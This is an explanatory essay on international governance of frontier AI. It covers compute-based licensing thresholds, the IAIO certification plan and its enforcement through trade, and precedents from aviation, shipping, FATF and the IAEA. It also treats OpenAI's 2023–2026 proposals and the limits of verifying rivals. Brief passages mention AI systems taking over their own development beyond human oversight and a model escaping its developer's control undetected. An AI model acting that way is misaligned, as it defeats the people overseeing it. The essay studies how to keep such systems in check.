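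The model and data-centre thresholds are fairly consistent, because a data centre at the licensing limit would need about a month to train a model that requires a licence. Such a data centre has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so if they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, reaching the model threshold of 10²⁴ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

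A smaller data centre with 500 chips could also complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run, but it would take about 58 days. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the operator would not need one, so nobody else would have a duty to report the run if the developer kept quiet. A developer could also split the work between two centres of 900 chips each and finish in about 16 days if the connection between them were fast enough. Trager and colleagues recognise the danger of split training and suggest that regulators might measure a data centre by its total computing speed and consider how close together the chips are and how fast the links between them run. Lowering the threshold would also help, but a centre with 100 chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 290 days, and there are far more centres of that size to license.

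### Market access as enforcement

The IAIO would have no power to fine anyone. It would rely on member countries to ban the import or sale of AI products unless every part of the supply chain that involved AI was in a certified country. Even a carmaker in a certified country might lose sales abroad if its engineers had used a design model trained in an uncertified one.

Members could also stop exporting advanced chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Certification would not guarantee access to these exports, since governments also restrict chip sales for other reasons.

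In the strongest version of the plan, a country must enforce these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a rule-breaker is expensive and loses goodwill, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under the plan, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own access to members' markets. Trager and colleagues point out that governments normally have to coordinate to enforce an agreement, whereas here they would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing it.

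A country's incentive to join depends on who has already joined. In an invented example, a country exports $10 billion of AI products a year and would spend $1 billion a year on meeting the standards. If members buy 5 per cent of those exports, staying out costs the country $0.5 billion a year, so it stays out. If members buy 40 per cent, staying out costs $4 billion, so it joins. The two costs are equal when members buy 10 per cent. The first members therefore need to include some large markets.

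By the same calculation, if a large market left and the members' share fell below 10 per cent, the country would have a reason to leave too, and its departure would weaken the incentive for everyone else. Trager and colleagues accept that losing a few key markets could start such a cascade. The strongest version of their proposal would also need more political will at the start.

Trade pressure has less effect on a government that sells little AI abroad or wants a dangerous capability for reasons unrelated to trade. It works better against a country that keeps its rules lax to attract business than against a deliberate weapons programme, where the chip export limits matter more.

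Enforcing the import ban would be difficult. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a phone which country the model on it was trained in, and would have to rely on documents. Trager and colleagues mention two partial solutions: recording each owner along the supply chain, as timber certifiers do from forest to shop, and having developers mark digital files to show where they came from. They concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

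The bans would also have to survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health and national security, so long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. To judge whether a restriction is necessary, WTO panels weigh the importance of the public interest it serves, how much it helps, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are confident that the public interest is important enough and think agreed international standards would help meet the other tests. A ban on dangerous models should be easier to defend than a ban on every car that an uncertified model helped to design.

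### Aviation and shipping

The plan borrows from three existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with more than 190 member states, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft. ICAO publishes the audit results but cannot ground aircraft.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the standards much of their force. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its supervision of aviation meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. It judges the government's ability to supervise airlines, not the safety of any one airline. Other large markets have similar rules. China, for instance, accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum.

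Costa Rica had been in Category 1 since 1996, but the FAA moved it down to Category 2, the failing grade, after a reassessment in October 2018. Costa Rican airlines could then keep their existing services to the United States but could not start new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list dated 18 April 2025, Costa Rica is back in Category 1, while Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states are in Category 2.

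The IAIO plan would be stricter than the aviation precedent in two ways. The FAA uses ICAO's standards but makes its own judgement, so the United States never has to penalise a country because an international body tells it to. Under the IAIO plan, an international body would decide and national governments would carry out the penalty. The penalty would also be harsher, since an uncertified country could lose its existing trade in AI products as well as new trade.

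Sources disagree about how much the penalties contribute to compliance. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, attributes the near-universal adoption of ICAO standards to Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, rather than to sanctions. Article 38 requires a state that departs from a standard to notify ICAO, and states prefer not to look bad to their peers. This may be a good model for ordinary safety, but it is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, because a government could fully comply by announcing that it does not test whether its models can help people make biological weapons.

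In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits member states and likewise has no enforcement powers. But if a state falls out of compliance with key standards, other countries' ports can detain its ships, refuse them entry or subject them to long inspections. Shipping is again easier to police than software, because the ship is physically in the port.

### Money laundering and the difference between law and practice

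The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering and terrorist financing, is the closest model for the IAIO's audits. Assessors check whether a country has adopted the FATF's 40 recommendations in law, then grade how well its system achieves 11 outcomes. The FATF may put countries with weak measures on a public "grey" or "black" list.

Trager and colleagues cite the record of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as evidence that their plan is feasible. In 2012, 36 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations, and by 2022 the figure was 76 per cent. These percentages come from the FATF's own review and measure only laws and regulations. In the same report, the FATF (2022) found that only 10 per cent of countries had effective systems for supervising banks and other businesses. While 52 per cent of countries had adequate laws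 to reveal who really owns a company, only 9 per cent were substantially effective at enforcing them. Of 120 countries assessed, 97 per cent had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in the private sector. The FATF says many governments take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

The improvement from 36 to 76 per cent is real and probably due in large part to the FATF, which credits its evaluations and follow-up. But 206 jurisdictions have committed to the recommendations, which leaves hardly any to serve as a control group. It is also hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, because criminals hide it.

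The 10 per cent figure matters more for AI because the IAIO plan relies on national regulators to catch dangerous models. Supervision is one of the weakest areas in the FATF's results. FATF assessors did find this weakness, so an international audit can reveal that a regulator is ineffective, but finding the weakness has not been enough to fix it.

Another difference is the checkpoint available to each regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the FATF as a model for harmonising, without a formal treaty, the checks that cloud providers make on their customers. The comparison works when a developer rents computers, because the cloud company controls access to the chips as a bank controls access to the financial system. A developer that owns its data centre has no such intermediary, so under the licences sketched above it would be both the operator and the customer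 and would have to report itself.

The other success that Trager and colleagues cite is in aviation. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to found ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. If passenger numbers had risen only a thousandfold, accidents per passenger would have fallen by a factor of almost 1,800. But the figures don't show how much of this improvement ICAO caused. The comparison starts from a single wartime year, and manufacturers have since built better engines, radar and navigation systems. Trager and colleagues say that much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

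Aviation also became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. A regime for catastrophic AI risk would have to prevent the worst accidents without first learning from one.

### A wider subject and a smaller circle of inspectors

Belfield places the IAIO on a spectrum with his own proposed agency, which would monitor individual companies and data centres. The IAIO could also monitor companies if their governments asked, and his agency would also rely on national regulators. He sees a larger difference in the fact that ICAO, the IMO and the FATF, unlike the IAEA, have no non-proliferation regime behind them. His Secure Chips Agreement would create such a regime by tying chip exports to the agency's findings. Certification would then be part of the inspectorate's work, and the optional export limits in the IAIO plan come close to the same arrangement.

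Trager and colleagues object to copying the IAEA because it reports violations to the Security Council, a slow and highly political process, while AI develops fast. They think a national regulator that deals with local companies every day could respond sooner. But a regulator might act too slowly, or not at all, against a national champion. The main remedy would then be to withdraw the whole country's certificate, whereas an inspectorate like the one in OpenAI's post could act against the single project.

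OpenAI's founders wanted an agency for existential risk, whereas the agency in the IAIO plan would concentrate on frontier AI but could deal with harms ranging from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety once governments agree on standards for them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, gives the same range.

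This flexibility is useful if governments want one system for all AI rules, but it makes the penalty harder to justify. If a single certificate covered both biological-weapons tests and bias tests, a country that tested carefully for weapons but had a weak law on bias in hiring software could lose its supply of chips. Governments might accept that penalty for a catastrophic danger but not for an ordinary one. Separate certificates would avoid the problem, but each extra standard would add an audit and a negotiation.

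The IAIO's remit is narrower than an inspectorate's in one respect, because it excludes military AI, which the plan defines as AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, including intelligence work. Trager and colleagues give three reasons. Private companies lead the field, with US firms investing about $47 billion in AI in 2022 compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Civilian regulation already has precedents and political support. Arms control is slow and often fails, so they don't want civilian rules to wait for it. They call for separate military agreements and expect civilian monitoring to provide useful practice for them.

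Because the exclusion covers military programmes, a government could train a model far above 10²⁴ FLOP in one and keep its certificate, even if a company would need a licence to train the same model. The danger from a stolen or uncontrollable model does not depend on who directs the project. Rival governments that worry most about each other's armed forces would gain little reassurance. Partly for this reason, the conditional treaty described earlier covers military models, though this would make it harder to agree on.

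Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could keep a register of who owns specialised AI chips and where they are, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. This would narrow the gap a little. If a country had imported 100,000 chips and its licensed data centres held 60,000, auditors would know that 40,000 were somewhere else, but not how they were being used.

### National regulators as a firewall

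Certification appeals to leading AI countries mainly because it would help keep their companies' knowledge secret. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body inspected the leading companies, knowledge of how to build their models would probably spread. If national regulators did the inspections instead, they could act as a "firewall" between the companies and international officials.

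The firewall works well when testers can write a standard without knowing any secrets. This is true of most tests for bias and some tests for public safety, such as checking whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, had recently run related tests on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Other standards are harder to write from outside. Trager and colleagues admit that the IAIO would set standards best if it knew exactly how developers build models, but that this knowledge could then leak from it. They give the example of an advance that makes training ten times more efficient. A company that made this advance could use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁴. The new model would be just as capable but would fall below the licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

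The company's own regulator might know this and lower the threshold at home. The IAIO could not sensibly lower it for everyone without learning of the advance, and telling the IAIO would risk telling the company's competitors. While only one company has the method, oversight by its national regulator may be enough. The IAIO might also work out how efficient training has become, without knowing the method, by comparing the compute used to train models with their test scores. Companies or regulators would have to share both numbers.

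Trager and colleagues also suggest copying the way the IAEA handles secret intelligence. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider information from national intelligence services. It had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, restricted the material to a few people and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the head of the agency in private. For AI, a government could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it, though other governments would have less reason to adopt it. Trager and colleagues conclude that such methods will help but not fully solve the problem, and that leading states will probably withhold some information that would serve the public interest.

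It is also hard to audit a regulator without breaching the firewall. The IAIO has to judge whether the regulator can catch a dangerous model. Auditors who read only the law, the procedures and the staff list cannot tell whether the regulator missed a serious fault in a model it approved. They can tell if they read the full test results and repeat some of the tests, but the firewall is meant to keep that material from them. Stricter secrecy therefore makes the certificate less reliable. This problem matters most in the countries with the leading companies, where the models are the most dangerous and the government has the strongest commercial reason to be lenient.

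Information can also leak from a national regulator. It would hold technical details from several competing companies, making it a valuable target for hackers, as Trager and colleagues recognise. The firewall mainly protects companies against foreign officials.

Better verification technology may eventually offer another way to protect secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 mechanisms for checking whether large-scale AI development follows agreed rules without exposing company or state secrets. One uses sensors attached to AI chips to account for the computing the chips do. The paper also lists research problems that must be solved before the methods would be ready. If such tools became reliable, foreign inspectors could confirm that a company had kept a rule and learn little else. Governments would then have less need for a firewall, and the case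 for certifying countries would rest more on cost and sovereignty.

### Who would join, and what came next

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to start the process at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and agree on the regime's structure within six months. They pointed out that 52 governments had negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month in 1944. They thought a small group of countries could begin and let others join later. A small group could agree more quickly and share secrets more easily, but outsiders would see its standards as less legitimate.

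The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership of governments and companies. Private bodies can move faster. The organisation that manages internet domain names works well without a treaty, but governments complain that they have too little say in it. Powerful countries might want reserved places on the board, like those the IAEA gives to the states most advanced in nuclear technology. On an AI board, those places would go to the countries whose regulators most need independent auditors.

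No such regime emerged within six months. Two years after the summit, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) still described the global system as showing signs of fragmentation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the IAIO plan, was one of the project's two leaders, and many of the contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. The report calls for a framework centred on the UN and criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". This could be a problem for the IAIO plan, because one of its main means of pressure is a threat to withhold chips, which Chinese participants already regard as hostile.

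Microsoft, which employed two of the plan's co-authors, came to favour a looser arrangement. In *Global Governance* (2024), the company says that identifying the functions AI requires should matter more than choosing an institution to copy. It treats controlling globally significant risks, such as help with biological weapons, and making national regulations compatible as separate goals. A certificate that covered everything from bias to public safety would combine them. Microsoft also notes that formal treaties were more likely to succeed when ICAO began, at the end of the Second World War, than they are now.

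Governments have already built some smaller parts of a certification system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, credits countries for having accreditation bodies that recognise foreign certificates, signing agreements on AI regulation with other countries, and covering AI services from abroad in their market-access rules. Its assessors rely on public searches for this part, so they can find a signed agreement but cannot tell whether a regulator has ever stopped a dangerous model. This part of the index is therefore more like the FATF's count of laws than the FATF's grades for effectiveness.

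Trager has since argued for a more modest step. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, he called for an international reporting regime for AI developers and compute providers, which would help governments detect attempts to avoid domestic regulation, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). If a developer rented 900 chips in one country and 900 in another, each regulator might see only a small customer, but the two reports together would show a training run large enough to need a licence.

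He, Anka Reuel and Lennart Heim, who all co-wrote the IAIO plan, also helped to write a paper on which AI rules need to be international. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that international cooperation is complex and costly, and that not every AI issue requires it. It assesses nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape the rules by moving, whether some countries lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national systems need to work together. It finds strong benefits from international action on compute providers, which the data-centre licence was meant to cover.

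## The case for a wider mandate and the case against any central body

Some critics think an inspectorate or a certification body, which would mainly check compliance, would do too little, because it would ignore harms that AI already causes and offer most countries nothing in return for obeying it. Others think governments need no central body, because national institutes could agree on common ways to measure AI systems and each government could decide what to do with the results. OpenAI, whose founders called for an international authority in 2023, took up the idea of a network of institutes in 2026.

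### Harms that already cross borders

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who had written a critique of large language models, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms already under way. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. A global agency limited to verifying catastrophic risks would leave out the same harms.

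Many of these harms cross borders. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label text, some of which described violence and sexual abuse. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women without their consent. Each government could keep the tool out of its own market but could not stop someone abroad from using it to make images of Indonesian or Malaysian women.

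The Grok case also shows that governments can act within days and without inspectors. Regulators could see the images and block the service. They could do neither with a dangerous model that nobody outside its developer has seen. Cross-border harm is therefore a good reason for common rules and cooperation between regulators, but a weaker reason for sending inspectors into data centres.

Critics of the narrow approach also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risk and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe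 but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

These results are about public opinion, and an agency's staff and diplomats' time may be more limited than people's capacity for worry. In 2023, OpenAI's founders made the opposite complaint, that rules for ordinary systems would dilute the focus on superintelligence. Both complaints depend on the same people having to do both jobs, so separate departments with separate budgets would partly address them.

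### What the IAEA offers in return for inspection

A more practical argument for a wider mandate is that offering help as well as inspection could attract members. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953 to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA's Statute gives it the aim of enlarging the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity". The agency helps countries set up cancer radiotherapy, breed crops and control insect pests by sterilising them with radiation. Inspection was at first mainly a condition attached to this kind of help.

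The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made the exchange more general. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits states that can help to do so. Article VI also commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament. Many governments had other reasons to sign, including alliances and American or Soviet pressure, so nobody can say how many the technical help persuaded. But non-nuclear states insisted on Article IV and have defended it at treaty conferences ever since.

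A body that only verified limits on catastrophic risk would give a country with no frontier developer little reason to join. Such a country would face few inspections, but it might need the agency's approval to import chips under Belfield's scheme, and Miotti's plan would bar it from ever building the most powerful systems. In return, it would gain a lower risk of disaster, which is worth a great deal because a pandemic engineered with the help of one country's model would spread to others. But it would get this benefit whether or not it joined.

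Wide membership matters more as computing spreads. As long as nearly all large data centres are in a few countries, the agency can carry out inspections without the other countries joining. Once developers can rent large clusters in the Gulf, India or Brazil, it needs those governments to let inspectors in.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 offers some evidence that financial help can persuade governments to join a treaty. It limited the production of ozone-destroying chemicals and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. China and India, whose production could have undone the agreement, did not join at first. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes, and both governments joined within about two years. The trade restrictions also gave them a reason to join, so the fund does not fully explain their decisions.

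Promotion also has drawbacks. In the United States, a single Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promotion weakened regulation. That same year, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states that received IAEA technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Governments that already wanted a bomb might also have asked for more of this help, so the link does not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes.

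For AI, the danger depends on what the agency shares. If a country uses a model that runs on someone else's computers, the owner can monitor that use and withdraw access, but nobody can take back the weights once the country has received them. Gifts of computing power fall between the two, and their safety depends on the threshold.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to help countries build their AI capacity. If all of it went to chips at an assumed $30,000 each, divided equally among 118 countries, each country would get about 850. With chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, each country could do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That is about a fourteenth of Belfield's threshold, so his agency could distribute the chips without bringing any country close to it. But it is seven times Miotti's moratorium threshold, so if MAGIC distributed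 the chips, it would be giving countries enough computing power to break its own moratorium.

### The United Nations: wide membership and few powers

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. It looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The report recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund, and a framework for governing data. A small office in the UN Secretariat would coordinate them.

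This agenda is wide but does not include an agency with power over developers. The group considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet. It thought governments might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It therefore disagreed with the inspectorate's supporters mainly about timing.

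In August 2025 the General Assembly created two of the recommended bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and summarises research in an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other groups together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. Every member state has a seat in the Dialogue, which answers the complaint about exclusion, but neither body can inspect a government suspected of hiding a dangerous project.

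In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues proposed a way to add powers later. Governments would sign a general treaty that commits them to share the benefits of AI, manage its global risks and make decisions in a way that countries accept as legitimate. Separate agreements, called protocols, would then set detailed rules on particular subjects, as the Kyoto Protocol did under the 1992 climate convention. A government worried about dangerous models and one that mainly wants access to AI could both have reason to sign the convention.

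Supporters of a narrow body reply that a wide agenda gives every government more reasons to object. They usually cite the Doha Round of trade talks, which governments opened in 2001 with some 20 subjects and a rule that nothing was agreed until everything was. Governments never finished the round, but in 2013 they agreed separately on one fairly technical subject, customs procedures, and that agreement came into force in 2017.

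In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on lessons from bodies in other fields to argue that strict rules keep some countries out, while rules loose enough for everyone to accept may change little. They thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but warned that locking in a bad one might be worse than having several overlapping bodies.

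A framework convention avoids part of this problem if its protocols do not depend on one another. To protect the ozone layer, governments signed a general convention in 1985 that required almost nothing, then two years later agreed the Montreal Protocol, which covered a short list of chemicals. A protocol on verifying catastrophic AI risk could likewise come first, along with a fund for countries that sign, and rules on bias or synthetic media could wait for a later protocol. Countries would still receive help in exchange for accepting inspections, as they do under the IAEA, but one set of inspectors would not be responsible for every harm. The leading AI states would still have to pay for the fund and let inspectors in.

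### A network of national institutes

Other writers want governments to use the institutions they already have. The main recent example is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, an essay published on 21 September 2026, two days before Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council. It focuses on frontier models and on recursive self-improvement, by which OpenAI means AI systems taking over more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI worries that people could lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understand.

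*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, the American institute, to lead the writing of standards together with national industry bodies and the AI safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics would advise. OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to write them into its own law.

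The standards would cover measurement, human oversight and incidents. Measurement includes how much of an AI company's research is done by machines on their own. Oversight includes which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. For incidents, countries would use common severity levels and reporting methods. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* that an OpenAI official told Axios the company wants the incident standards to cover failures in tests before release as well as those in the outside world.

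Common measurements would prevent some disagreements between governments about which models are dangerous. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten. An institute that gives it a single attempt will most likely report that it cannot break in. An institute that allows 20 attempts and counts any success has about an 88 per cent chance of reporting that it can, since the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. Both institutes have tested honestly, but their governments may well disagree about whether the model is dangerous. If the institutes agree on the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model may use, any remaining disagreement is about what level of risk to accept.

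One argument for stopping at a network of national institutes is speed, because the institutes already exist and can compare methods without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. Another is that measurement has to come first, since inspectors can enforce a limit only if someone can measure whether a model has exceeded it, and measures of self-improvement barely exist. A network is also harder to capture than a single agency. If one institute becomes too friendly with the companies in its country, the others can repeat its tests, provided they have access to the model. And a government that dislikes a standard can decline it without breaking up the network.

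The proposal also suits the United States government, which rejects global governance of AI. It suits OpenAI too, because no foreign official could delay one of its models.

### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2026

OpenAI's position changed in stages. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes two possible futures. If AI develops like earlier technologies, OpenAI expected ordinary policy tools to work, and it wanted few new rules for systems at about the level of that time. If superintelligence arrives unusually fast, it doubted that typical regulation could do much. In that case, it expected to work with the executive branches and agencies of several countries, including the safety institutes, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. The post does not mention an international authority.

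OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint added detail for the United States. The company asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once the institute has the staff and money to do it. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also regularly examine the leading developers' internal use of powerful models, their security and their progress towards self-improvement. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, points out that the document is unclear about what should happen if the tests suggest a model is too dangerous to release.

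On 9 September OpenAI went further. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules and for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He said companies should put safety standards ahead of faster progress if they could not have both. He wanted independent verification to replace a system in which laboratories largely set their own rules, but he was describing American law and named no international body to do the verifying.

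| Question | OpenAI's founders in May 2023 | OpenAI from June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the systems? | An international authority | In the United States, CAISI and private assessors that it certifies |
| What triggers the checks? | A threshold of capability or compute | Capability, measured with benchmarks |
| Who can stop a release? | The authority could restrict deployment | The developer decides; CAISI recommends changes |
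| Do international rules bind countries? | The authority would enforce limits on projects above the threshold | Each government decides whether to adopt the standards |
| How would development slow down? | Leading developers agree on a yearly limit, and the authority backs it | Countries share standards for when to slow or stop |
| What happens to small developers? | They stay outside the rules | They stay outside the rules |

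The largest change is in who makes the final decision on releasing a model. The 2023 proposal would have let a foreign inspector keep an OpenAI model off the market, but the powers that the 2026 papers describe for CAISI would not let even an American inspector do so. Congress could still pass a stricter law, and Lehane expected to support bills that OpenAI would have written differently.

The company still wants special rules for only a handful of laboratories and still leaves ordinary safety to national or local law. Lehane's post, for instance, supports a Californian bill on companion chatbots for teenagers without suggesting that other countries should copy it. The 2026 papers also keep the founders' order of voluntary practice first and national law next, but they end with common standards rather than an international authority.

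OpenAI has not ruled out the last step. Its June blueprint says the network of institutes could in time build the methods and trust that governments would need to assess whether "agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". That is close to a definition of security verification, although the blueprint does not say who would enter whose laboratories.

In a speech at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman repeated the comparison with the IAEA, saying the world might need something like it to coordinate on AI and respond quickly when circumstances change. But in a Financial Times article in July he called for a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*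 (2026). The IAEA's arrangement also offers technology to countries that follow the rules. A purely security-minded body would drop that offer, which requires somebody to judge whether a country has followed them.

Altman told the Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and again called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The essay OpenAI had published two days earlier draws comparisons with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority.

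Those comparisons give less support to a loose network than the company suggests. Aviation has a treaty, a central body (ICAO) that runs compulsory audits, and large markets that penalise countries with poor supervision. Finance is closer to a loose network. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes standards for how much capital banks should hold, but these have no legal force until governments adopt them. The committee grades its members' rules against the standards and publishes the results. In 2014 it graded the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU remained a member and kept its most important exceptions for years.

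### Checking a rival without inspectors

Governments can learn from a network how to test a model, but to know what a rival is doing, they also need access to the rival's models. None of the ten institutes on OpenAI's list is Chinese. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes the network's purpose as letting "democracies and like-minded nations" share evaluations. Such countries already trust one another fairly well, and the secret projects that worry Washington are in other countries.

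The weekend before OpenAI's essay appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a separate dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that posed a national security risk, according to Curi. This would help if both governments wanted to contain the same accident, but it would rely on each to report its own failures.

Governments have reason to doubt each other's reports of accidents. When a reactor at Chornobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. Fallout makes a large accident hard to hide, so a state that breaks the convention can expect its neighbours to find out. An AI model that escapes its developer's control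 on an internal network might leave no trace that other countries could detect.

Agreements without inspectors have also failed when a government was determined to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious for years but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

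Supporters of a network could point to a better precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their long-range missiles, without inspectors on each other's territory. Each counted the other's launchers from satellites and promised not to interfere with the count. This worked because a missile silo is large, stands still and has only one use. Satellites can find a large data centre and give some idea of its power supply, but the building looks the same whether the chips inside are running models for customers or training a model that an agreement prohibits.

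National institutes can test some of a rival's models without permission. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Such tests are useful, but they happen after release and don't cover the systems that a company keeps for its own research, where OpenAI expects self-improvement to begin.

Companies might do some of the checking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Authority is a private organisation that examines its member firms and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI body with those powers would be stricter with its members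 than OpenAI's international standards would be with countries, but Chinese developers would probably not join it.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by ai-today.org. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone loses ground, while common rules would let each one know what its rivals had to do. It leaves the exact thresholds open but suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

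Each developer calculates that score on its own computers. Outsiders could confirm it only by running the model themselves, and a foreign institute has no right to demand access to an unreleased model.

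## Can a threshold pick out the systems that matter?

An agency limited to verifying catastrophic risks must first decide which systems to check. The proposals offer two tests, one based on how much compute went into training a model and the other on what the finished model can do. Most treaty designs start with compute because inspectors can estimate it before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a model to examine.

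### What inspectors can check today

In its 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists what an outside party could check now or soon. Inspectors could establish how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training models and running them. They could also check where the training data came from and whether the developer carried out the safety tests it promised. The board counts on audits, records that are hard to falsify, and employees, who would need legal protection to report that their employer's claims are false.

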